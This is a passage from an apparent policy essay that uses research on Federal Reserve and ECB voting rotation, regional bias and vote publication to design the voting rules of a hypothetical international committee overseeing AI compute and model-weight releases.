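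The governors bargained over each part of the new formula. Those from large countries wanted to keep the total at 18 votes, several from small countries wanted more, and the group settled on 21. The Dutch opposed counting population because Poland would then have taken the Netherlands' place in the top group after joining the euro. Luxembourg, which has few people and many banks, wanted the financial sector to count.

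Officially, the ECB left out population because it is an economic body, not a political one, although population already made up half of its capital key. The European Parliament's economics committee preferred to keep one vote per governor but wanted population included if votes had to rotate. Howarth inferred much of this from interviews and the outcome because the Governing Council did not publish its discussions.

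Before the reform, governors from the five largest countries had five of the 18 votes, or 28%. Now they have four of 21, or 19%. Howarth describes their voice as hardly diminished, which seems generous, but without the reform they would have had only 15% with 27 governors and six Executive Board members all voting. Governors from small countries accepted the change partly because the large countries also have to sit out in turn. A similar rule for an AI committee would mean asking the United States and China to go without a vote at some meetings.

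*Supranationalism in Monetary Policy Decision-Making* (Badinger and Nitsch, 2012) argues that equal votes on the ECB's Governing Council make sense only if governors set aside their nationality, and doubts that they do. It suggests either no longer giving every country a seat or weighting votes by country. Neither would work well for AI. Sovereign states would be unlikely to join without some claim to a seat, and weighting votes by computing capacity would give one country most of the votes. The ECB's voting groups are a workable compromise because they let large members vote more often, but not in proportion to their size.

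### Formulas that go out of date

The Fed's century-old district boundaries now spread votes unevenly across the economy, as Fos and Xu (2024) point out in *Do the Voting Rights of Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Matter?* They note that the San Francisco district has grown in importance since the mid-1980s. The district covers nine western states, including California, and about a fifth of Americans live there. Yet its president shares one vote with the presidents of the Minneapolis and Kansas City banks, while only two presidents, Chicago's and Cleveland's, share another. Fos and Xu find that interest rates would have followed a noticeably different path if votes had matched the districts' economic size. They list redrawing the boundaries as one possible remedy.

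The IAEA has tried to update its Board and failed. A 1995 IAEA paper records that five delegations wanted two more seats for globally advanced members, to make room for South Korea and Ukraine. In 1999 the members approved an enlargement to 43 seats, but it takes effect only when two-thirds of them formally accept it and 90% of those voting confirm a list that assigns every state to an area. By 2025, according to Mayhew, 68 states had accepted. The number needed had risen from 96 in 2007 to 120 as new countries joined the agency. Acceptances have lately grown by about one a year and the number needed by slightly more, so the amendment may never take effect.

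The ECB's capital key has worked much better because it changes by calculation. The statute requires new figures every five years, and the ECB also recalculates when a country joins the EU. The first key gave Germany's Bundesbank 24.5% of the capital and the Banque de France 16.8% (ECB 1998). By January 2007, according to *Capital key weightings*, the shares had fallen to 20.5% and 14.4%, mostly because the EU had gained twelve members. The voting groups for interest rates also change with the GDP figures, but changing their formula would require EU leaders to agree unanimously and every member state to approve. An AI treaty could copy this by fixing the formula in its text and recalculating the ranking on a schedule.

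### Where the computing is

The United States and China would lead almost any ranking of host states. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares. (The newer estimate of 10% for China comes from customs records and domestic production, so the lower figure is not evidence that China's share fell.) *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which uses Epoch's database of notable models, shows that the two countries account for nearly all of the computing used to train frontier models in 2026.

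China's share is hard to estimate. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the published Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds. Epoch's best guess is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's total, but the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the gap between the low and high estimates amounts to about one of the 15 votes in a proportional system. A ranking would put China second either way, which makes it the better method when the data are this poor.

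The main contest would be for third, fourth and fifth place. Epoch's list of planned clusters includes a campus in Abu Dhabi that could draw 5 gigawatts by 2030, one in South Korea of up to 3 gigawatts, and others of a gigawatt or more in Saudi Arabia, France and India. Many of these plans will slip or shrink, but any of them could change the order. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that even the American lead is "fragile", because power grids, permits and political opposition are slowing construction in the United States while Gulf states court developers with energy and capital.

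The ranking would also depend on whether countries are credited with the computing power they host, own or use. The Emirati company G42 is to build the Abu Dhabi campus and operate it with American companies, so either country could claim it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because many owners rent out capacity remotely.

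The same problem arises across the industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and identifies which countries hold a position in each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam shows the opposite pattern, with one position held by its own companies and four located on its territory.

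A sensible ranking would count both data centres and developers' headquarters, because the government where a data centre stands can let inspectors in, and the government where a developer is headquartered can compel it to hand over records.

Any ranking by computing capacity would go out of date quickly. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Over five years, the interval the ECB uses, that rate would increase capacity almost 400-fold, and the chips behind the old ranking would make up about 0.3% of the total. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that quarterly chip sales have grown more slowly since 2024, at 2.5-fold a year, but five years at that pace would still mean roughly 100-fold growth. After two years at the faster rate, the old chips would make up 9%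 of the total. Annual rankings would be more accurate, but members would spend more time disputing the figures, so two years looks like a fair compromise.

### The model body

An invented committee, the model body, illustrates these choices. It has 38 member states and, like the Governing Council, 21 votes. Six central members always vote. The five highest-ranking host states share four votes, and the other 33 states form 11 constituencies of three states, each constituency with one vote.

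| Group | Members at the table | Votes | Share of votes | Votes per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central members | 6 | 6 | 29% | 1 |
| Host states | 5 | 4 | 19% | 0.8 |
| Other states | 33 | 11 | 52% | 0.33 |
| Total | 44 | 21 | 100% | |

States are ranked every two years on an index that gives equal weight to the computing power on their territory and the computing power their companies own anywhere. A state that drops out of the top five joins the constituency of the state that replaces it. The ranking is automatic, so nobody has to ratify it, although the founders would have to agree in advance on who supplies the data and who settles disputes over it.

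The 33 other states choose their own partners, as IMF members do, and central staff assign any state that has not joined a constituency by a fixed date. Neighbours would be natural partners, though states that share a language might have more to tell one another about how models fail. Central staff would need to keep some rivals apart, since three governments that cannot agree would waste their shared vote.

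Host states have 2.4 times as many votes per state as the others. On the Governing Council, the large countries have only about 1.2 times as many. Even so, the hosts would have good reason to complain, because if the United States were one of them, it would have on average less than 4% of the votes but about 72% of the computing power. The 11 constituencies could carry a simple majority on their own if they all agreed.

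The model body would also be crowded, with 44 seats. Badinger and Nitsch report that most central banks have rate-setting committees of about five to ten people. Howarth quotes Willem Buiter, a former Bank of England rate-setter, who thought that 21 members would be unwieldy and 30 "a mob". In the 1980s the United States objected to proposals for a 44-seat IAEA Board, partly because consensus would be harder to reach. Sending one delegate per constituency would cut the number to 22, but two-thirds of the non-host states would then have no delegate of their own in the room.

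Even with 44 seats, the model body leaves out 155 of the UN's 193 members, more than the 118 that the UN's advisory body counted as absent from existing initiatives. States that join later could enter existing constituencies without adding votes. But if every UN member joined, about 17 states would share each of the 11 votes, and each state would hold its shared vote for about seven months in a decade.

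## Rotating the votes

In the model body, three states share each constituency's vote, and the five host states share four votes. The usual way to share a vote is to take turns, as the regional members of the FOMC and the Governing Council do. Research on the Fed suggests that whose turn it is affects both the committee's decisions and members' effort.

### The two schedules

US law sets the FOMC's voting rotation. The New York president votes every year, and the other eleven presidents belong to four groups that each have one vote.

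| Banks | How often each president votes |
|---|---|
| New York | Every year |
| Chicago, Cleveland | Every other year |
| Boston, Philadelphia, Richmond | One year in three |
| Atlanta, Dallas, St. Louis | One year in three |
| Kansas City, Minneapolis, San Francisco | One year in three |

A turn lasts from January to December and covers eight scheduled meetings. All four shared votes pass to new presidents each January, in an order that repeats every six years and has not changed since 1942. For 2026, *The Big Picture* (2025), a column for investors, lists the voting presidents as John Williams (New York), Beth Hammack (Cleveland), Anna Paulson (Philadelphia), Lorie Logan (Dallas) and Neel Kashkari (Minneapolis). If one of them cannot attend, a president from the same group normally votes instead. Fos and Xu compared the legal schedule with the voting record from 1969 to 2019 and found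 mismatches in 1% of cases.

Voting rights at the ECB rotate monthly. The governors from Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands share four votes, so one of the five sits out each month and each votes 80% of the time. Since Bulgaria joined the euro area in January 2026, the other 16 governors have shared 11 votes. Five of them sit out each month, and each votes about 69% of the time, down from 73% when there were 15. According to Baez Seara and Deyanova, the rotation follows the alphabetical order of the countries' names in their own languages and started at a random point in the list.

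Monthly rotation does not give every governor the same number of voting months in a year. Under the ECB's 2025 calendar, the governors of Croatia and Malta could vote in eight months, and those of Estonia and Finland in ten. The Governing Council also sets interest rates only eight times a year, so some governors sit out a month with no rate decision.

When the next country adopts the euro, a third group will be created, and the countries at the bottom of the ranking will lose the most. Governors in the middle group would vote 73% of the time and those in the bottom group 50%. In a euro area of 27 countries, those shares would fall to 57% and 38%.

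### Evidence that a vote moves the interest rate

All the Reserve Bank presidents attend and speak at FOMC meetings, so the rotation might be a formality. Fos and Xu (2025) tested this in *When Do FOMC Voting Rights Affect Monetary Policy?*, using 472 meetings from 1969 to 2019. They asked whether the federal funds rate, the Fed's main interest rate, responds more to economic conditions in the districts whose presidents have a vote.

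The effect of having a vote would be hard to test in most committees, because influential members tend to get the votes. The FOMC provides a natural experiment because its votes rotate on a schedule from 1942, regardless of economic conditions. Fos and Xu also checked that a district's recent inflation did not predict whether its president would vote the following year. If the interest rate responds to a district's inflation only in years when its president votes, the vote is the most likely reason.

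They found this pattern in some meetings but not all. In the meetings where it appeared, both inflation and unemployment in the voting districts affected the interest rate, while those in the other districts had no detectable effect. The result persisted after they controlled for national conditions and the Fed staff's forecasts.

The July 2024 draft by Fos and Xu gives the sizes, for inflation only. They estimated this equation:

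change in interest rate = a + b₁ × (inflation in voting districts) + b₂ × (inflation in non-voting districts) + c × (previous interest rate)

Across all meetings, neither b₁ nor b₂ was distinguishable from zero. The main result comes from the 206 meetings in which inflation differed most between districts, excluding years when the interest rate was close to zero. In those meetings, an extra 0.1 percentage points of monthly inflation in the voting districts raised the interest rate by about 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The same increase in the non-voting districts raised it by about 1 basis point, which could easily be chance. A one-standard-deviation rise in the voting districts' inflation raised the interest rate by 10 to 13 basis points, about half the Fed's usual quarter-point step.

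The contrast between the two groups is less sharp than it sounds because the estimate for non-voting districts is imprecise. Its 95% range runs from about −2 to +4 basis points, so these districts may have had a fair amount of influence. The evidence that votes matter is stronger. Fos and Xu simulated 5,000 random voting schedules, and only about 3% produced a result for the voting districts as statistically strong as the real schedule did.

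The claim has also become narrower from draft to draft. Fos and Xu's November 2022 draft used 488 meetings up to 2021 and put the effect at 11.5 basis points. The abstract of their December 2023 draft did not limit the result to periods when inflation differed a lot between districts, but the July 2024 draft did. Another version of *When Do FOMC Voting Rights Affect Monetary Policy?* finds the effect in 130 meetings in which the interest rate was a relevant tool, inflation differed substantially between districts and the vote was unanimous. Limiting the claim to meetings where districts differed makes sense, since it can hardly matter who votes when every district has the same inflation. But each new condition also gives the researchers another chance to find a pattern by luck.

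The unanimous votes suggest that members can influence a decision without voting against it. The chair probably looks for an interest rate that the voting members will accept, and gives less weight to those without a vote. Transcripts of 365 meetings support this. According to the 2024 draft, governors mentioned a district's cities, companies and institutions about 51% more often when its president had a vote, and spoke of the district more favourably.

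Rotation does not seem to make the FOMC more erratic or more divided. In *Membership Turnover and Policy Disagreement at the FOMC*, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2025) estimated a model of 274 meetings and found that turnover among voters did not make interest rate changes more volatile. In the model, the chair proposes an interest rate and needs the approval of the median voter, who changes with rotation and new appointments. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) finds almost no relationship between the mix of voting members and how much disagreement the FOMC's minutes record. That is unsurprising, because the minutes also cover what nonvoting members say.

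### How long the effect lasts

Fos and Xu found that the tilt towards the voting districts did not even out over a few years, even though every district gets a turn to vote. They estimated that interest rates from 2000 to 2005 would have been 36 basis points higher if the FOMC had given equal weight to inflation in all twelve districts, and that some distortions could take decades to correct.

*How the Fed rotation changes monetary policy*, a December 2025 post on the investment blog klementoninvesting, reported a much larger figure from the 2025 version of the study. On average, the rotation had kept interest rates lower than they would have been if every president had always voted, and by the end the gap was about 100 basis points. The blog attributes this to members usually choosing between a rise and no change, or a cut and no change. If presidents from low-inflation districts happen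 to be voting while rates are going up, rates will peak too low, and the next year's voters will start from that lower rate.

These figures probably overstate how long a distortion lasts. Under the equation in the 2024 draft, a gap shrinks by only about 1.5% at each meeting, so it would take about 45 meetings, or nearly six years, to halve. Fos and Xu also held the gap constant in periods when districts had similar inflation. A real committee that had set its rate too low would see inflation rise across the country and would probably correct the mistake sooner. Fos and Xu acknowledge that they leave out how a different interest rate would have affected inflation. Still, the direction of their finding is plausible. If each decision starts from the previous one, a distortion can persist even after the turns to vote have evened out.

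An AI committee would have this problem with compute thresholds. If states that favour a high threshold hold the votes when the committee first sets one, later members will be arguing about changes to it after developers have already built their plans around it.

### What members do without a vote

A member without a vote might speak more to compensate, or might lose interest. *Voting right rotation, behavior of committee members and financial market reactions* (Ehrmann, Tietz and Visser, 2021) tests which happens at the FOMC. It uses transcripts of 160 meetings and about 2,800 speeches from 1994 to 2013, 875 of them about monetary policy.

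They assumed that a president has more to say when unemployment in the district is far from the national average, and uses more negative words when it is high. They then compared how strongly each president responded to these conditions in years with and without a vote. If presidents were compensating for not having a vote, they would respond more strongly in years without one.

They found mostly the opposite. Presidents responded more strongly to conditions in their districts in the years when they could vote, in public speeches and in meetings. This was also true after meetings with dissents, when more was at stake in the next decision. In the 2022 version of the study, Ehrmann and colleagues call this a motivation effect.

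Financial markets reacted less to a president's speeches in voting years, even though the president had more formal power then. Ehrmann and colleagues suggest this is because speeches in those years contained more regional news, while bond traders care mainly about the national economy.

This supports Judge and Menand's suspicion that a vote encourages regional officials to gather better information. On an AI committee, a member of a three-state constituency might therefore be less engaged two-thirds of the time. But the study measured how much presidents said and in what tone, so it cannot show whether their contributions were more useful in voting years.

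Members without a vote may also compensate in other ways. Fos, Tamburelli and Xu (2025), in *Local Monetary Policy*, studied the discount window, through which Reserve Banks make short-term loans to banks in their districts. The interest rate on these loans is the same across the country, but each Reserve Bank decides whether to lend. Using data on 7,843 banks from 2010 to 2022, they compared discount window loans with loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which the Fed does not control. This helps separate what banks wanted to borrow from what the Reserve Banks were willing to lend.

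When inflation rose in a district whose president had no vote, discount window lending there fell relative to the other loans. A one-standard-deviation rise in inflation widened the difference by about 0.11% of a bank's assets, roughly the size of the average bank's discount window borrowing in a quarter. When the president had a vote, the two kinds of loan responded similarly to inflation. Fos and colleagues conclude that Reserve Banks tighten credit locally when they have less influence over the national interest rate. The evidence is indirect because they did not observe Reserve Banks turning down requests for loans.

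The two findings are compatible. Presidents without a vote seem to speak up less for their districts and to use the tools they still control. States on an AI committee would control far more than a Reserve Bank does. A state that could not vote on a testing standard might delay inspectors' visits, apply the standard loosely or pass a stricter law of its own. This risk matters most for decisions that national authorities must carry out.

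Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of the ECB. In a VoxEU column about their FOMC research, Ehrmann and colleagues noted that academics had paid little attention to rotation in general. The ECB would be harder to study because its Governing Council takes most decisions by consensus and does not publish how each governor voted. Its rotation also began only in 2015. The effect is probably weaker at the ECB, where just six of the 21 governors have no vote each month, than at the Fed, where seven of the twelve presidents have no vote for a whole year.

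### Many small decisions and one permanent one

The model body would vote about 20 times a year. A host state would have no vote on four of those decisions (20%), and a constituency member would have no vote on 13 or 14 (two-thirds).

Rotation is tolerable for routine decisions. Over six years there would be about 120 votes, and the three partners in a constituency would cast about 40 each. A state that sat out this year's vote on testing standards could vote on next year's revision. The committee could correct any mistake it had made in the meantime, though the Fed's experience suggests this may take longer than members expect.

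Approving the publication of a model's weights is different, because no later vote could reverse it. Even if the schedule is fair over a decade, each constituency member has a two-thirds chance of having no vote on that decision. A state that cared especially about three such decisions would have a 30% chance of having no vote on any of them.

Rotation can also change the outcome. Suppose a developer asks to publish the weights of a model above the threshold, and the ten votes of the central members and host states split evenly. In each of the 11 constituencies, two states oppose the request and one supports it, so 22 of the 33 non-host states are against publication. Under a simple majority rule, the request needs 11 of the 21 votes, so at least six must come from the constituencies. If the state voting for each constituency is chosen at random, there is a 12% chance that supporters hold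 at least six of those votes and the request passes.

If the vote had been about a compute threshold, the committee could take it up again. After the next rotation, the vote would pass to an opponent in every constituency where a supporter had just cast it. Supporters would then have at most five constituency votes, so the committee could not make the same mistake twice in a row. A mistaken decision to publish model weights, however, cannot be reversed. If the committee faced five such requests, with the voters drawn at random each time, there would be a 48% chance that it approved at least one. More decisions make the average result fairer, but they also make at least one permanent mistake more likely.

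If rotation led the committee to refuse a safe model, the mistake would matter less than approving a dangerous one, because the developer could apply again a few months later.

The example depends on partners disagreeing. If all three members of a constituency want the same thing, it does not matter which one votes. If the same 22 opposed states were grouped with states that agreed with them, supporters could hold at most four constituency votes, and the request would always fail. This is a good reason to let states choose their partners, as the model body does.

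### Comparing the remedies

Several changes to the schedule could reduce these problems. The table shows how each would affect a constituency member in the model body, assuming eight meetings a year.

| Arrangement | Longest wait between turns | Chance of having no vote on a given decision |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of one year | 2 years | 67% |
| Turns of one meeting | 2 meetings (about 3 months) | 67% |
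| Staggered turns of three meetings | 6 meetings (about 9 months) | 67% |
| Random draw for each decision | No fixed limit | 67% |
| Vote for the state concerned | Depends on the schedule | 0% for that state, 67% for others |
| Fractional votes for all | None | 0% |

**Shorter turns.** At the Fed, the same five presidents vote at eight meetings in a row, so their districts' conditions can push the interest rate in the same direction all year. Turns of one meeting would change the voters each time and spare states a two-year wait. But every state would always have to be ready to vote, which would be hard for governments that cannot afford supporting staff. Members might also put in less effort for one meeting than for a year of them, but nobody has tested this.

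**Staggered groups.** All four shared votes on the FOMC rotate at once, so the mix of regions can shift sharply. Fos and Xu calculated that if the four districts with the highest or lowest inflation held those votes, average inflation among the voting districts could move by more than one standard deviation. An AI committee could have about a third of its constituencies change voters at each meeting, so only three or four votes would rotate at a time. This would make decisions steadier, but it would not help a state whose turn came just after an important vote.

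If the votes rotated on a fixed schedule, developers could apply when the voters were likely to favor them. The Fed does not have this problem, because nobody outside the committee decides when it votes on interest rates. Suppose every constituency changed its voter at each meeting, so that the same three groups of voters took turns. In the example above, there would be a 37% chance that one of the three groups would approve the request, and a developer who knew the states' views could wait for that group's meeting. Drawing the voters at random after the application arrives would prevent this. But if the developer could reapply at every meeting and face a new draw each time, its chance of approval within a year would rise to 65%. Random draws would therefore need a rule against reapplying until the developer had changed the model or its safeguards.

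**A guaranteed vote for the state concerned.** If a state has a case before the International Court of Justice and no judge of its nationality is on the bench, it may choose a judge for that case. An AI committee would find it harder to identify the state concerned. The developer's home state is an obvious candidate, but guaranteeing it a vote would favour approval. Many other states could argue that they were especially exposed to the model.

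A right to speak would be easier to grant than a vote, but every state in the model body already has that right. The Fed's transcripts suggest that people have less influence in discussions when they can't vote. Letting a state submit written evidence that central staff had to answer before the committee voted would help more.

**Votes for all.** Giving every member one vote would shift power to the regional members. If all the regional presidents voted every year, they would have 12 votes on the FOMC to the governors' seven, and Ann Owen, a former Fed economist, told Marketplace (2019) that they would dominate it. In the model body, giving each of the 44 members one vote would cut the central members' share of the votes from 29% to 14%. Taking votes away from all the regional members would also end the unfairness, but Fos and Xu expect that Reserve Bank presidents would then lose interest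 in the FOMC, and Ehrmann and colleagues' findings suggest the same.

Fractional votes would avoid both problems. On every decision, each constituency member would cast a third of a vote, each host state 0.8 of a vote, and each central member one vote. The total would still be 21, and each group would keep its share. In the example above, the request to publish the weights would fail in any month, with about 8.7 votes in favour and 12.3 against.

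The ECB introduced its rotation to keep decision-making manageable as the euro area grew. But all its governors still attend and may speak, so the rotation does not make the meetings smaller. It does preserve the principle that every voting governor has one full vote, though an AI committee whose members represented governments would need that principle less.

The model body should therefore rotate votes on standards, thresholds and other decisions that it can revise, with staggered turns of three meetings. All 38 states should cast fractional votes on anything permanent, above all the publication of weights. Collecting every state's vote would take longer, but central staff can hold a model back in the meantime. Nobody knows whether a third of a vote on every decision would motivate a government as much as a full vote on every third decision.

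## Whether regional members vote for their own region

Fos and Xu found that US interest rates lean towards the districts that have a vote, but this does not show that the presidents casting those votes favour their districts, since they may just know more about them. The founders of an AI committee need to know which explanation is right, because regional votes are worth having if they bring in local knowledge but much harder to defend if they bring in only local interests.

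### Bias and information

Suppose factories in Ohio lay off workers, and the president of the Cleveland Fed votes for a lower interest rate than the rest of the FOMC wants. The president may be biased, wanting to protect jobs in Ohio even if prices then rise too fast elsewhere. Or the president may believe the layoffs are an early sign of a national slump, and providing that kind of information is one of the main reasons to have regional members.

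Regional members' votes may follow local conditions because the members know more about their region or because they favor it, so a link between votes and local conditions cannot show which explanation is right. A biased member should favor the region more when people there are about to decide on the member's job, since local knowledge does not improve at such times. If the difference is only in what members know, it should also stop affecting their votes once they share the information. A member who tells the committee about local layoffs and still dissents has either failed to persuade the others or wants something different from them.

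The best test would be to check whether members who dissented because of conditions at home regularly foresaw what then happened across the country. If they did, their votes carried information.

### Dissents at the Fed

Most research on regional voting uses dissents, which are votes against the interest rate that the chair proposes. A dissent can be for "looser" policy, meaning a lower rate, or "tighter" policy, meaning a higher one. *Regional Dissent* (Bobrov, Kamdar and Ulate, 2024; published in an economics journal in 2025) compares the votes of Reserve Bank presidents with unemployment and inflation in their districts. It covers the 224 scheduled meetings from 1990 to 2017 and leaves out New York, whose president never dissented. Of the remaining 896 votes, four at each meeting, 17 were dissents for looser policy and 82 were dissents for tighter policy.

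They scored a looser dissent as 1, a vote with the chair as 0 and a tighter dissent as −1, and estimated this equation:

vote = a × (district inflation) + b × (district unemployment) + meeting effect + president effect

The meeting effect removes everything the voters at a meeting had in common, including the state of the national economy. The president effect removes each president's lasting preference for high or low interest rates. If presidents voted only on national conditions, a and b would both be zero.

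Bobrov and colleagues found that when unemployment in a Federal Reserve district was one percentage point higher, the district's president was 9.2 percentage points more likely to dissent in favor of looser monetary policy. The 95% range runs from about 2 to 17 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The 9-point figure measures a shift along the whole scale from −1 to 1. Only about 2% of the votes were dissents for looser policy, so they are unlikely to account for the whole shift. Presidents from districts with high unemployment probably also dissented less often for tighter policy.

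Bobrov and colleagues found no detectable effect of local inflation, but they do not conclude that presidents ignore local prices. They attribute the result partly to their data, which covered only 35 states, came out quarterly and relied on selected large cities. They also report that Fos and Xu found that local inflation predicted whether a president would dissent, but not in which direction.

The effect of unemployment also depended on who chaired the committee. Under Alan Greenspan, up to the end of 2005, it was 5.6 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. From 2006 to 2017 it was 13.3 points. The ranges around these estimates overlap, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Presidents dissented about twice a year under Greenspan and 5.5 times a year afterwards. Many accounts describe Greenspan as discouraging dissent, and a strong chair can evidently reduce the number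 of dissenting votes without removing the disagreements behind them.

Bobrov and colleagues take no position on why the presidents voted this way. Presidents may care more about their districts, perhaps because they answer to local boards of directors. They may have better information about their districts and think it holds for the whole country. Or they may hear most from the industries that dominate their districts, such as oil in Dallas, and mistake conditions in those industries for conditions in the national economy. That would be an honest mistake, but it would affect the interest rate in much the same way as bias.

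Eichler and Lähner (2016) found in *Do Federal Reserve Bank Presidents' Interest Rate Votes in the FOMC Follow...* that presidents who dissented gave more weight to their district's economy in the year before their own re-election than in other years. Information cannot easily explain this timing, which suggests that at least part of the tilt comes from a wish to please the people who decide on the job.

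Eichler, Lähner and Noth (2015), in *Regional Banking Instability and FOMC Voting*, found that from 1978 to 2010 FOMC members were more likely to vote for lower rates when banks in their district were in worse shape. The effect was strongest among Reserve Bank presidents and members who had worked in finance. This could be because former bankers understand weak banks better than their colleagues do, or because they sympathise with them more. These votes are the closest parallel in central banking to those of a member with a national AI company to protect.

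### Why earlier studies disagreed

The first studies of regional voting reached opposite conclusions. Bobrov and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Geoffrey Tootell, an economist at the Boston Fed, which found that regional conditions had little or no effect on presidents' votes from 1965 to 1985. Tootell thought presidents cared more about their reputation as national policymakers. A 1992 study by John Gildea found that regional unemployment helped predict the votes.

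Meade and Sheets (2002), in *Regional Influences on U.S. Monetary Policy*, distrust Gildea's result because much of the early research looked only at dissents, or only at meetings that ended in a split vote. A researcher who leaves out the members who agreed with the chair cannot tell whether local conditions made dissent more likely.

Their own study covered all 2,403 usable votes from 1978 to 2000, including 198 dissents. Members dissented for lower rates 9.9% of the time when unemployment in their region was more than 1.5 points above the national rate, and 1.3% of the time when it was more than 1.5 points below. No member from a region in the high-unemployment group dissented for higher rates.

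Surprisingly, the link was stronger for the governors in Washington than for the Reserve Bank presidents. The law requires governors to come from different districts, but they can have little connection to the districts they represent. Lawrence Lindsey, a Harvard economist whom the Senate considered in 1991, qualified for the Richmond seat because he owned a house in Virginia, where he had spent five of his 36 years.

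A few individuals may account for much of the result. The governors who held the Boston seat cast 31 dissents, all for higher rates, and those who held the Chicago seat cast 31, all for lower rates. These 62 dissents are roughly 60% of the governors' total. Martha Seger, one of the Chicago governors, often told the committee what she heard from people in Detroit's car industry. When she cited those conversations in 1988 and dissented for lower rates, she may have been defending the industry or passing on a useful warning.

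Meade and Sheets also separated long-lasting unemployment gaps from short-term ones and found that only the long-lasting gaps predicted dissent. This counts against the information explanation, since everyone on the committee already knew which regions had been doing badly for years. But Bobrov and colleagues found an effect even after removing each president's lasting tendencies.

In *Regional economic conditions and monetary policy*, Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea (2008) used transcripts to infer which policies members wanted, whether or not they dissented. Regional unemployment affected the presidents' preferences, but the evidence for governors was weaker, whereas Meade and Sheets had found stronger evidence for governors. National conditions mattered more than regional ones for both groups. Chappell and colleagues could not show that regional influences had changed the policy the committee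 adopted.

Bobrov and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Alexander Jung and Sophia Latsos, who found that few presidents showed regional bias in their votes under Greenspan. That agrees with the weak result in *Regional Dissent* for the same years. Different periods, chairs and measures seem to explain most of the disagreement.

A shortage of dissents also makes regional voting hard to detect. Bobrov and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the data available at successive dates from 2000 onwards. Except briefly around the 2008 financial crisis, the link between votes and regional unemployment was not statistically detectable until about 2015. An outsider who began watching in 1990 would have needed about 25 years of published votes to be reasonably sure that regional conditions mattered.

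### Reconstructing the ECB's decisions

The ECB does not publish individual votes, so researchers have tried to infer them from the interest rates that the Governing Council chose. In *Behind closed doors*, Hayo and Méon (2013) first estimated the rate each country would have wanted. They used Taylor rules, formulas that give a higher interest rate when inflation is above target or output is above its trend. In the best-known version, a country with 3% inflation, a 2% target and output 1% above trend would want a rate of 6%. They took most of their formulas from estimates of how national central banks had set rates before the euro.

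They then combined the countries' preferred rates under 14 scenarios and compared each result with actual rates from 1999 to 2006. The scenarios differed in whether members voted, bargained or were dominated by the president, and in whether they wanted the best rate for the whole euro area or for their own country.

The scenario that best matched the actual rate assumed that every member wanted the best rate for their home country and bargained with a weight based on the size of that country's economy. It missed the actual rate by 0.86 percentage points on average and accounted for 78% of its variation. A scenario in which every member sought the best rate for the euro area, as is their legal duty, missed by 1.04 points on average and accounted for only 25% of the variation.

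This evidence is suggestive but not strong. All 14 scenarios produced rates that were too high on average, so none describes the Governing Council well. A scenario in which governors looked after their own countries and the Executive Board looked after the euro area did nearly as well as the best one. Hayo and Méon also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish hard bargaining from a discussion in which members persuade one another.

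McNeil (2020), in the Dalhousie University working paper *Modeling interest rate setting at the European Central Bank with bargaining models*, reached a different conclusion. McNeil argues that the formulas from before the euro are misleading because many countries were then tying their currencies to the German mark and had to follow German interest rates. McNeil estimates that the German rate had a weight of 0.64 in Dutch interest rate changes and 0.46 in French ones. If a formula leaves this out, the effects of German policy are wrongly attributed to Dutch or French preferences.

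After removing the German influence, McNeil compared the models with actual rates from 1999 to 2013. Models in which members considered the whole euro area did slightly better than those in which they considered only their own countries. With members weighted by economic size, the typical error for monthly rate changes was 15.1 basis points in the first case and 16.3 in the second. The best models mixed the two, with most countries' members considering either only the euro area or only their own country. McNeil also found little sign that policy favoured the largest economies.

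Both studies depend on a guess about the rate each country would have set for itself. Published votes would make that guess much less important, though some uncertainty would remain.

*Representatives of Highly Indebted Euro States in the ECB Governing Council*, by the German economic research institute ZEW Mannheim, examines members' public statements from spring 2021 about the ECB's emergency bond purchases. These purchases helped keep governments' borrowing costs low during the pandemic. ZEW sorted members into "doves", who wanted the purchases to continue, and "hawks", who wanted an early end. Public debt averaged 133% of GDP in the doves' home countries and 71% in the hawks'. The link between home-country debt and members' positions was weaker for the Executive Board than for the national governors.

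In *ECB Council Members' Objectives and Public Debt at Home*, Heinemann and Kemper (2026) used language models to score how much 4,680 speeches by members from 1997 to 2024 stressed price stability and five other goals, such as financial stability and a fairer distribution of income. As a country's debt rose, its governors put less stress on price stability and more on other goals, above all distribution. Countries with high debts might appoint more dovish governors, but the choice of governor explained only part of the change, so individual governors also seem to have shifted their emphasis as debts at home grew.

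Bias explains this better than information does, because a government's debt is weak evidence about inflation across the euro area but gives that government a direct reason to want low rates. The governor of a heavily indebted country might still have good reason to warn other governors about a bond market crisis.

Speeches are also an uncertain guide to votes. ZEW notes that governors may aim their speeches mainly at the public at home and take a different position in private. Bobrov and colleagues cite evidence that Federal Reserve Bank presidents gave more weight to regional information when they spoke in their own districts than elsewhere. Heinemann and Kemper used only speeches available in English, which probably left out many that governors gave to home audiences.

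Members of the ECB Governing Council do not always divide by country. ZEW Mannheim's *ECB Governing Council Has Adopted a Significantly More Hawkish Tone* (2026) reports that their public positions differed little before the meeting of 11 June 2026, when the war in Iran had raised fears of inflation. Members seem less likely to vote by region when a danger threatens them all in much the same way.

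### Whether to publish votes

The FOMC names its dissenters and gives their reasons. The ECB has published summaries of the Governing Council's discussions since 2015, but it does not report how individual members voted. In September 2012 Mario Draghi, then the ECB's president, told a journalist that there had been one dissenting view on a decision but left the journalist to guess whose it was.

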